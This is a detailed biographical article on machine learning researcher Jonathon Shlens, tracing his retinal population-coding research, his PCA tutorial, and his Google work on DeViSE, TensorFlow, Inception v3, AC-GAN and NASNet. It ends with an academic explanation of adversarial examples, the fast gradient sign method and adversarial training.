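# Jonathon Shlens: from retinal neuroscience to Google Brain and Google DeepMind

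## What did Shlens study before he joined Google?

Jonathon Shlens is a machine learning researcher who trained as a neuroscientist. He is a principal scientist and research director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit. Since joining Google in 2010, he has worked on image recognition, image generation, inputs that fool neural networks, and perception for driverless cars.

Apart from his papers, the main record of the years before that is the short biographies that go with his talks. The one for Shlens's *Learning representations of the visual world* lists a doctorate in computational neuroscience from UC San Diego in 2007 and three posts before Google: research fellow at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (a large American funder of biomedical research), research engineer at Pixar Animation Studios, and Miller Fellow at UC Berkeley. A 2018 biography from MIT Brain and Cognitive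 Sciences lists the two fellowships but not Pixar. Neither dates these posts, and the Pixar job could have come before the doctorate. Miller Fellowships go to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate, so his was probably between 2007 and 2010.

His doctoral adviser is also uncertain. The most likely candidate is E.J. Chichilnisky, a retina researcher who spent 15 years at the Salk Institute in La Jolla before moving to Stanford in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Eduardo J. Chichilnisky, Ph.D*. He is last author, usually the senior scientist's place, on most of Shlens's retina papers, but that doesn't prove he was the adviser. Academic Tree's *E. J. Chichilnisky*, an entry in an online genealogy of scientists, lists nine graduate students, and Shlens is not among them. Shlens also had ties to UC San Diego. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2005)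 lists addresses for him at both Salk and the university's Institute for Nonlinear Science, and Henry Abarbanel, a physicist at the university, co-authored two of his early papers.

### Recording many cells at once

Nearly all this early work is about retinal ganglion cells, nerve cells in the eye whose electrical pulses (spikes) carry visual signals to the brain. In humans, roughly a million of them carry all the information behind visual perception (Turner, 2017, *Circuit mechanisms underlying the encoding of ethologically relevant visual stimuli*). Spikes look much alike, so the signal lies in when a cell fires and, possibly, in which other cells fire with it.

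To record from many cells at once, experimenters lay a piece of isolated retina, ganglion cells down, on a flat array of tiny electrodes. Each cell's spikes change the voltage at several nearby electrodes in a distinct pattern, which software uses to assign each spike to a cell. When two cells fire at almost the same instant, their patterns overlap, and ordinary sorting can miss one of the spikes. This is a serious problem for researchers studying synchrony, because they need to count those events. In 2013 Jonathan Pillow and Shlens, as equal contributors, published a sorting algorithm meant to remove this artefact.

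Researchers can also check whether the recording is complete. Each retinal cell responds to light in one small area, its receptive field, and the receptive fields of a given cell type cover the visual field like floor tiles, so a cell missing from the recording leaves a hole.

Standard models assumed that retinal cells fire independently, as Shlens pointed out in *Exploring the network structure of concerted activity in the primate retina*, an invited physics talk in March 2008. That assumption lets a scientist describe the retina one cell at a time. If it is wrong, reading the cells separately may lose information, and there are far too many joint firing patterns to track in a large group of cells. If each cell is either firing or silent in a short time bin, three cells have 8 possible joint patterns, and a hundred cells have about 10<sup>30</sup>.

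This work grew out of an ongoing dispute. In *Multineuronal Firing Patterns in the Signal from Eye to Brain*, Schnitzer and Meister had reported that groups of cells in the salamander retina, some with seven or more members, fired together far more often than expected by chance, and that such groups might account for over half of all recorded spikes. They interpreted the patterns as specific messages to the brain. If they were right, explaining population coding (how a group of nerve cells jointly represents information) would require working out what each group signal meant.

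### The pairwise model

Shlens and his co-authors asked whether something much simpler could produce the same group patterns. Their tool was a maximum entropy model, the least structured probability distribution that still matches chosen measurements. Here the measurements are how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires together. Write $x_i = 1$ if cell $i$ fires in a time bin and $x_i = 0$ if it stays silent. Among all distributions that match those measurements, the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum P \log P$, has the form

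$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big)$$

Each $h_i$ sets how readily cell $i$ fires, each $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly cells $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this the Ising model and use it to describe magnets. If every $J_{ij}$ is zero, the model treats the cells as independent.

The model always fits two cells, because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are facts to fit, so a real test needs at least three. In an invented example, each of three cells fires in 100 of 1,000 bins, and each pair fires together in 30, where independence would give 10. Given those counts, all three cells could fire together in anywhere from 0 to 30 bins, and the pairwise model predicts one number in that range.

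| Pattern in 1,000 bins | Independent cells | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| All three silent | 729 | 775 |
| One given cell fires alone | 81 | 55 |
| One given pair fires without the third | 9 | 15 |
| All three fire | 1 | 15 |

The fitted values are $h \approx -2.64$ and $J \approx 1.33$. If the third cell is silent, a spike in one cell multiplies the odds of a spike in another by $e^{1.33}$, or about 3.8. If all three cells fire together in about 15 bins of the recording, pairwise interactions are enough to explain it, but 28 such bins would mean that something is acting on the three cells as a group.

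### What the monkey recordings showed

*The structure of multi-neuron firing patterns in primate retina* (2006), with Shlens as first of eight authors, ran this test on macaque monkeys. The group recorded nearly complete mosaics of several hundred parasol cells, a major ganglion cell type with an ON form that responds to brightening and an OFF form that responds to darkening. Under constant light, pairs fired in synchrony several times more often than chance. The pairwise model removed about 98% of the distance between the observed pattern frequencies and the independent model, or about 99% of the part that recurred in repeated measurements. Shlens, Field and colleagues published a correction to the paper in January 2008.

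The version that scored so well also allowed only adjacent cells in the mosaic to interact. A hundred cells have 4,950 pairs, but if each cell has about six neighbours, only around 300 of those pairs are adjacent. Cells further apart can still fire together more often than chance without a connection between them. Suppose three cells, A, B and C, sit in a row, with the rates from the example above for A–B and B–C and no interaction between A and C. A and C will fire together in about 14 bins of 1,000, against 10 if they were independent, because both tend to fire when B does.

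*The structure of large-scale synchronized firing in primate retina* (2009), with Shlens first of seven authors, extended the idea to whole populations of roughly 50 to 100 ON parasol cells. Interactions between neighbours reproduced 99% of the spatial structure and scale of the synchronized firing. Redundancy was limited, since a cell's neighbours predicted no more than 20% of the variability in its firing. In these cells, large synchronized groups seem to arise from coupling between neighbours, without any need for a special message. This does not refute Schnitzer and Meister outright, since they worked on a different animal.

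A second team reached a similar result in the salamander at about the same time. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, by Elad Schneidman and colleagues, also applied the pairwise model to cultured cortical neurons, where it captured over 95% of the correlation structure in groups of ten. The salamander recordings covered up to 40 cells as the retina responded to naturalistic movies, and a model that assumed the cells fired independently predicted them poorly. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that when patterns are grouped by the number of active cells, the independent model's predictions are anti-correlated with the data.

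### How far the pairwise result reaches

The most damaging criticism was about the number of cells studied. Roudi and colleagues (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that below a crossover point in the number of cells, a pairwise model's success has no predictive power for a large system. When cells are few and fire rarely, most bins hold no spike or one spike, so once a model matches the single cells and the pairs, there is little left for it to mispredict. Most of the neural systems studied by then fell below the crossover. The 2009 paper partly addresses this because it dealt with complete populations, though it compared the spatial pattern and extent of synchrony and could not count all 10<sup>30</sup> patterns.

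The pairwise model did fail in larger recordings. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, recorded up to 120 salamander cells during natural movies. From about 40 cells upward, the pairwise terms no longer sufficed, and the model needed an extra term to control how many cells fire at once. Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014), in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*, report that pairwise terms capture nearly everything for some inputs and circuits, while higher-order terms matter for others. Steady light and a single cell type, as in much of the monkey work, may well favour the pairwise model.

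Another worry is that the good fit is weak evidence about retinas. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that pairwise models also approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well, so a high score may come partly from the mathematics. This worry seems to me to apply less to the nearest-neighbour finding than to the pairwise finding, because a general argument about pairs wouldn't explain why the interactions follow the layout of the mosaic.

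### Adding time and the stimulus

A pairwise maximum entropy model describes snapshots of neural activity, so it can't represent one spike raising the chance of another five milliseconds later. It also leaves out the stimulus. In *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) built a model that includes both time and the stimulus. Shlens is the second of seven authors.

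The data came from 27 parasol cells, 11 ON and 16 OFF, which filled a small patch of macaque retina without gaps. The stimulus was flickering black-and-white noise that refreshed 120 times a second. The model gives each cell a firing rate

$$\lambda_i(t) = \exp\Big(k_i\cdot s(t) + g_i\cdot y_i(t) + \sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}\cdot y_j(t) + b_i\Big)$$

where $s(t)$ is the recent light, $y_i(t)$ the cell's own recent spikes and $y_j(t)$ the recent spikes of another cell. The filters $k$, $g$ and $c$ are lists of weights on those recent events, and $b_i$ is a constant. Because the terms add inside an exponential, each one multiplies the rate. For one ON cell, a spike in a neighbouring ON cell briefly tripled the rate, while a spike in a nearby OFF cell lowered it.

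The team fitted the model to seven minutes of recording, then refitted it without the coupling filters $c$. The coupled model reproduced the timing correlations of all 351 pairs. The uncoupled one did not reproduce the sharp peak of near-simultaneous spikes. The two were almost equally good at predicting a cell's average response to a new stimulus, capturing 80–95% of the variance in 26 of the 27 cells. But on single trials, the coupled model predicted spikes about 8% better, measured in bits per spike. Some of a cell's apparent noise is shared with its neighbours, so their spikes help to predict it.

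Pillow and colleagues then tried to recover the stimulus from the spikes. For each 150-millisecond segment, they combined the prior probability of every possible stimulus with the probability that the model gave to the observed spikes, and used the mean of the resulting distribution as their estimate. Decoding with the coupled model recovered 20% more information than with the uncoupled one, and 40% more than with the best linear method. For isolated pairs of cells, the gain was at most 10%, in line with earlier studies, so studying only pairs would have understated the effect.

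The spikes contain the 20%, but the experiment could not show whether the brain extracts it. The experiment also used flickering noise, which is very different from a natural scene. The coupling filters do not show physical connections either. In 2012, Vidne, Ahmadian and colleagues, with Shlens third of nine authors, reported that direct coupling between neighbouring parasol cells is weak, but that the cells receive strong shared input, which earlier models had not allowed for. Researchers still use pairwise couplings. Hoshal and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus invariant aspects of the retinal code drive discriminability of natural scenes*, found that a sparse set of strong couplings stays consistent across natural movies and artificial stimuli, and helps to identify the scene.

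Shlens co-authored other retina papers up to 2013, mostly from further down the author list. The best known is probably *Functional connectivity in the retina at the resolution of photoreceptors* (Field, Gauthier and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010), which measured connections between the input and output layers of the macaque retina, cell by cell. He is seventh of its thirteen authors. A few more followed while he was at Google.

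### The tutorials

Shlens also wrote five tutorials, on principal component analysis, independent component analysis, entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and models of neurons like the one above. He is the only author of *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, the one that people outside neuroscience are likely to know. Its first version (Shlens, 2003), written four years before he received his doctorate, lists a UC San Diego address, and version 3.02 (Shlens, 2014) lists a Google address.

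Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which data vary most. The tutorial's running example is a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras. Each camera records two coordinates, giving six numbers per frame, but the ball moves along a line, so one number is enough to describe its position. The method finds that line without prior knowledge of the spring. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the data (the table of how each pair of measurements varies together), the variance along a direction $u$ of length one is $u^{\mathsf T}Cu$. The directions the method looks for satisfy $Cu = \lambda u$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along $u$. For two measurements that each have variance 2 and covariance 1, the direction in which both rise together has variance 3 and the direction at right angles to it has variance 1, so keeping only the first retains three quarters of the total variance.

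The tutorial derives all this informally first, then proves it. UT Austin's course page *Principal Component Analysis* still refers students to it, and *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026), a paper on how the method can mislead, cites it alongside the standard textbook.

### From spikes to neural networks

The coupled retina model resembles the neural networks Shlens later worked on. It multiplies inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A fitting procedure picks the weights that best account for the data. A neural network stacks many layers of such operations, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs to the next, and large networks have millions or billions of weights. Neural networks are named for a loose analogy with nerve cells, but the units in most image networks pass on numbers instead of spikes.

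An image classifier is a network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled examples. For each example the program computes an error, commonly $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes $\partial L/\partial w$ that say how much the error would change if each weight $w$ rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

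$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size is $\eta$. For a weight of 2.0, a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Training repeats this update over the examples, usually in small batches, until the error stops falling. The slope of the error can also be computed with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed, which becomes important for adversarial examples.

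ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the standard test of such classifiers for most of the 2010s. The common version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images for comparing models. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong. The looser top-5 measure exists because many photographs contain several objects but carry one label, and because some classes, such as the many dog breeds, are easy to confuse. Random guessing would give a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%.

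## What did he help build in image recognition and image generation at Google?

Shlens joined Google in 2010. The Google Brain project began in 2011, according to *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), which he co-authored. It's unclear when he joined that team. His main papers from 2013 and 2015 list his employer only as Google, while those from 2017 and 2018 list Google Brain. He was probably working closely with the team by 2013, since his best-known paper of that year used its training software, DistBelief.

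Much of Shlens's early work at Google dealt with how many things a vision system might have to name. *Fast, Accurate Detection of 100,000 Object Classes on a Single Machine* won the best paper award in 2013 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. He is the fourth of its six authors.

### DeViSE and classes without pictures

An ordinary image classifier can assign only labels from its training list. It also treats those labels as unrelated, so calling a tiger shark a bull shark counts as the same mistake as calling it a teapot. The 2013 paper *DeViSE*, by Frome, Corrado, Shlens and four colleagues, used text to address both problems. The first three contributed equally, according to a note on the paper. Shlens and Frome also presented the live demonstration at the NIPS conference, where the paper appeared.

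The team began with two separately trained networks. The first learned a vector (a list of 500 or 1,000 numbers) for each of about 155,000 terms, by predicting the words near them in 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia text. Terms that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "tiger shark" lands next to "bull shark". The second was a copy of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The researchers removed its final layer, which chose among 1,000 labels, and trained a matrix $M$ to turn the network's output $v$ into a point in the space of word vectors. For each training image they reduced this loss:

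$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j\neq \text{label}} \max\big[0,\; 0.1 - t_{\text{label}}Mv + t_j Mv\big]$$

Here $t_{\text{label}}$ is the vector of the correct word and $t_j$ is the vector of a wrong word. Suppose an image scores 0.60 against the correct word. A wrong word that scores 0.55 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one that scores 0.45 adds nothing, because the correct word already leads by more than 0.1. The researchers also tried only moving each image closer to its correct word, and got about half the accuracy.

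DeViSE labels a new picture by finding the nearest word vectors, so it can choose any term that has a vector, even if the training set had no picture of it. On the 1,000 familiar classes, its top-5 accuracy was 78.4%, against 78.5% for the ordinary classifier, and its wrong guesses tended to be closer in meaning to the right label. On 1,589 unseen classes closely related to the familiar ones, its first guess was right 6.0% of the time, and the right label was among its first 20 guesses 36.4% of the time. Across all 20,841 unseen classes, those figures fell to 0.8% and 6.0%, still far above chance. An ordinary classifier would score zero on unseen classes.

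But those tests restricted the model to unseen labels, so it could not mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one. When Frome and colleagues included the training labels too, its first-guess accuracy on the easier set dropped from 6.0% to 0.8%. The model was strongly biased towards classes it had already seen, which a system in real use would have to handle.

### How much of TensorFlow is his?

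Shlens's website lists "the invention of TensorFlow" among his accomplishments. TensorFlow is Google's software for building and training neural networks, the successor to DistBelief. The 2015 paper that introduced it lists its 40 authors alphabetically, so his place, 27th, doesn't show how much he contributed. *TensorFlow*, a second paper by Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016), has 22 authors, not including Shlens. The biography for one of his talks calls him a "core contributor", which fits this record better than "invention" does, if that word suggests one inventor.

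In 2016, the Google Research blog post *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow* thanked him and three others for the systems infrastructure behind a release of image models. Another Google Research post that year listed him among eight people who supplied model definitions and trained weights. In March 2016 he wrote the post *Train your own image classifier with Inception in TensorFlow*, which showed outside users how to train their own classifiers.

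A TensorFlow programmer describes a calculation as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and arrays of numbers called tensors flow along the connections. The software assigns each node to a processor and moves data between machines, so nearly the same program can run on a phone or on hundreds of servers.

TensorFlow also computes the gradients needed for training. For example, if the error is $(wx-y)^2$ with $w=2$, $x=3$ and $y=5$, the product is 6, the difference is 1 and the error is 1. To find how the error changes with $w$, TensorFlow works backwards, multiplying the slope of the square, 2, by the slope of the product with respect to $w$, 3, to get 6. It adds a node for each of these backward steps, so researchers don't have to derive millions of slopes by hand. Google released TensorFlow as open-source software in November 2015, and by May 2016 more than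 60 teams at the company had used it.

### Inception v3

One early use of TensorFlow was to train Inception v3, an image classifier. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the classifier a month after TensorFlow's release. Shlens is fourth of the paper's five authors. He did not co-write the original Inception paper, which introduced the 2014 network GoogLeNet. The new paper describes ways to make that design larger without wasting computation.

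These are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights for each pair of input and output channels. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with two layers of 3×3 filters. Each output of the second layer depends on a 3×3 patch of the first layer's outputs, and each of those depends on a 3×3 patch of the input, so together the two layers cover the same 5×5 area. They use $9+9=18$ weights, 28% fewer than the 5×5 filter. The team also put a nonlinear function between the two layers. In a control experiment, top-1 accuracy was 77.2% with this function and 76.2% without it.

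The same trick saves even more weights with long, thin filters. A 1×7 filter followed by a 7×1 filter covers a 7×7 area with 14 weights instead of 49. The researchers found that this worked poorly in the early layers but very well in the middle of the network.

Label smoothing, the paper's other lasting idea, changes the training target. Normally the target is a probability of 1 for the correct label $y$ and 0 for everything else, which rewards the network for becoming ever more certain. Label smoothing uses

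$$q'(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta_{k,y} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $\delta_{k,y}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. With $K=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, as in the ImageNet experiments, the target is 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the others. The error becomes $-\sum_k q'(k)\log p(k)$. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9001 and spreads the rest evenly, its error is about 1.01. If it gives the correct label 0.999, its error rises to about 1.38. Under the ordinary error, $-\log p$, the second answer would have looked better (0.001 against 0.105).

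The table shows how the improvements added up on ImageNet when the network processed one view of each image. From the third row on, each version keeps the changes in the row above it.

| Version | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 29% | 9.2% | 1.5 |
| Best earlier Inception network | 25.2% | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| New layout and a better training rule | 23.1% | 6.3% | 3.8 |
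| Label smoothing added | 22.8% | 6.1% | 3.8 |
| First 7×7 filter split into 3×3 filters | 21.6% | 5.8% | 4.8 |
| Inception v3 (adjusted side classifier) | 21.2% | 5.6% | 4.8 |

The side classifier is an extra output partway up the network, used in training. Label smoothing contributed 0.2 or 0.3 points, much less than the change to the first filter. Four copies of Inception v3, combined and run on many crops of each image, reached 17.3% top-1 error and 3.5% top-5 error. These results leave out about 1,800 blacklisted validation images, and including them raised top-1 error by around 0.2 points.

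### AC-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. By 2016 GANs could make convincing small images of narrow subjects, but they worked poorly on datasets as varied as ImageNet.

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the generator a class to draw and gave the discriminator a second task, which was to name the class. Shlens is the last of the three authors, and his website lists Augustus Odena among his former interns and residents, so he probably supervised the project. The method, AC-GAN for short, has two terms:

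$$L_S = E[\log P(\text{real}\mid X_{\text{real}})] + E[\log P(\text{fake}\mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

$$L_C = E[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{real}})] + E[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

$E$ is an average over images and $c$ is the intended class. $L_S$ is high when the discriminator identifies the source correctly, and $L_C$ when it identifies the class correctly. The discriminator is trained to maximise $L_S+L_C$ and the generator to maximise $L_C-L_S$, so their objectives conflict on the source but agree on the class.

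In an invented example, the discriminator gives a generated image of a zebra a 0.9 probability of being fake and a 0.2 probability of being a zebra. That image contributes $\log 0.2-\log 0.9\approx-1.50$ to the generator's score. A better image, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, would contribute about 0.18.

Odena and colleagues generated 128×128 images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained 100 separate AC-GANs, each on ten classes, because image quality dropped sharply when one model of the same size was trained on more.

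They also proposed two tests of the results. To measure discriminability, they ran the generated images through Inception v3 and counted how often it predicted the intended class. It did so for 10.1% of the full-size images, compared with 81% of real images. The figure fell to 5.0% when the researchers shrank the generated images to 32×32 and enlarged them again, so the extra pixels carried information about the class.

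The diversity test measured visual similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 100 random pairs of images in each class. A high average means that the generator produces very similar images for that class. The paper highlights that 84.7% of classes had diversity comparable to real data, but the threshold was lenient, since a class passed if its images were more varied than those of the least varied class in ImageNet. Mean similarity was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. A more useful finding is that the classes with little variety also tended to be the ones Inception v3 couldn't recognise, which counts against the idea that GANs improve quality by giving up variety.

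In 2019 Mingming Gong and colleagues argued that part of the lack of variety came from the method itself, because $L_C$ rewards the generator for images that are easy to classify. The generator can raise that term by avoiding unusual or ambiguous members of a class, such as a dog that could belong to either of two breeds, even though real photographs include them. Gong and colleagues proposed a modified version called the Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN.

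### NASNet

People designed Inception v3 by hand, through much trial and error. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) used an algorithm to do part of this design work, an approach called neural architecture search. Shlens is the third of the paper's four authors.

The team searched on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, because searching on ImageNet would have taken too much computation. They limited the search to reusable building blocks, called cells, and set the network's overall layout themselves. A normal cell keeps the image grid the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. Because the network is a stack of these cells, the same cell designs can be used for small or large images.

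A controller network generates each cell as five blocks. For each block, it selects two inputs, one of 13 operations to apply to each input, and a way to combine the results. That allows around $2\times10^{18}$ sequences of choices for one cell, counting duplicates. The program then builds the network, trains it for 20 passes through the data, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. It uses that accuracy to adjust the controller so that designs like the successful ones become more likely. After testing 20,000 networks, the researchers fully trained the best 250 and chose among them.

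The search took four days on 500 graphics processors. The NASNet paper gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours, but four days on 500 processors is 2,000 GPU-days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a later search method, gives 1,800 GPU-days, which matches four days on the 450 processors mentioned in the NASNet paper's appendix. The team estimated that the search was about seven times more efficient than the previous version of the method.

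For ImageNet, Zoph and colleagues stacked more copies of the best cells and trained all the weights from scratch, so only the design carried over. The largest network reached 82.7% top-1 and 96.2% top-5 accuracy. Its top-1 accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of the best published hand-designed network, and it used about a quarter less computation per image. It also matched the top-1 accuracy of an ensemble of four Inception v3 networks. A small version for phones reached 74.0% top-1 accuracy, compared with 70.6% for MobileNet, a hand-designed network that used about as much computation.

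Zoph and colleagues tested how much the search algorithm contributed by making every choice at random instead. The controller's best network beat the best random one by over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but they also called random search "slightly worse" and took its good results as a sign that the search space was well built. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as ENAS, a descendant of the method that needs much less computation. Much of the credit for NASNet therefore seems to belong to the people who chose the operations and the stacked layout, which they had drawn from successful hand-made networks.

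### Did better ImageNet scores matter elsewhere?

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on other image datasets. They compared 16 networks on 12 other datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when they kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, and 0.96 when they continued training the whole network on the new task.

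The 0.99 correlation depended on the researchers training every network in the same way. With publicly released versions, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a set of training techniques that slightly improved ImageNet scores but produced features that transferred much worse. One of these techniques was label smoothing, which came from Shlens's 2015 paper.

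Pretraining on ImageNet also helped very little with some fine distinctions. On a dataset of 196 car models, Inception v4 reached 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without it. On a dataset of aircraft, the gap was 0.2 points. Better network designs scored higher on both datasets, even when trained from scratch.

### What has lasted

None of these systems is close to the state of the art now. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, displaced GANs for most image generation in the early 2020s. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still gives the AC-GAN losses and presents AC-GAN as a follow-up to an earlier design that fed the class label to both networks. Users still tell current generators what to draw, but usually with a sentence instead of one of 1,000 labels.

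DeViSE's central idea is still in use, but newer systems are more accurate. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also places images and text in a shared space, but it trains its image and text networks together on 400 million captioned images and recognises unseen classes far more reliably. Transformers, a type of network first built for language, have replaced convolutional networks like Inception v3 and NASNet for many tasks. Many researchers have moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch or to Google's own JAX.

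Label smoothing is still a common option in training recipes. Inception v3 is also used to evaluate image generators through the Fréchet Inception Distance, a widely used score that compares the network's internal responses to real pictures with its responses to generated ones.

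## What is his connection to AI safety, and has he stated views on it?

Shlens's main connection to AI safety is a paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a reason such inputs exist and a fast way to make them. Shlens is the second of the three authors, and the paper has no breakdown of who did what.

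Christian Szegedy and others had reported this problem in 2013. The problem matters for safety because a model can score well on a test set and still fail when somebody tries to fool it. Attacks also work on physical objects and can make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, as Elsayed and Mozer (2024) note in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*.

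### The fast gradient sign method

Whereas training adjusts a network's weights to lower its error, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ its error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one slope for each pixel value instead of one for each weight. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much each pixel changes. If three pixels have slopes of 0.3, −0.002 and 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, they change by +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007.

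FGSM can ignore the sizes of the slopes because, if no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes. FGSM needs one backward pass through the network, whereas earlier attacks needed a slow search for each image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a version that aims for a particular wrong label by computing the error for that label and changing the image to reduce it.

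In the paper's famous example, GoogLeNet, the 2014 Inception network, labelled a photograph of a panda as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That step is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, and people can't see the difference.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had previously suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps with some overfitting.

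A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score then rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. In an invented example, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so each input adds only 0.001 to the score.

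| Number of inputs | Rise in score from the attack | Typical shift from random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 784 (a 28×28 grey image) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 (a 224×224 colour image) | 151 | 0.39 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, but the attacker's changes all push the output in the same direction. The example keeps the weights the same size as $n$ grows, which makes the argument look stronger. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect of the attack grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

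Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but many of their components are nearly linear because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension in this, because the same near-linearity also makes the networks easy to fool.

### Error rates and adversarial training

Most of the paper's tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Maxout networks, which were then close to the state of the art, normally got about 1% of them wrong.

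| Model and test set | $\varepsilon$ | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (no hidden layers), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These changes are much bigger than the change to the panda image. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits easily. Kurakin and colleagues later tested FGSM on ImageNet and found top-1 error rates of about 63–69% for changes of 2 to 32 levels out of 255, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

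Goodfellow and colleagues also used the attack as a training method. At each step they made fresh adversarial examples against the current network and minimised the average of two errors, one on the clean images and one on the altered ones:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac12 J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 J(\theta, x', y)$$

This cut the maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or about ten fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits. A larger network's error fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. That was the best published result for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels, though it was statistically tied with an earlier 0.79%.

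The gain against FGSM itself was much larger, with error on adversarial examples dropping from 89.4% to 17.9%. As the cancelling in the linear example would suggest, training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. But when the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### How well has the linear explanation held up?

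The paper has evidence for linearity beyond the success of FGSM. When the researchers moved an image along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Linearity also explains why an image made to fool one network often fools another. If both networks learn roughly the same weights, the same direction will fool both.

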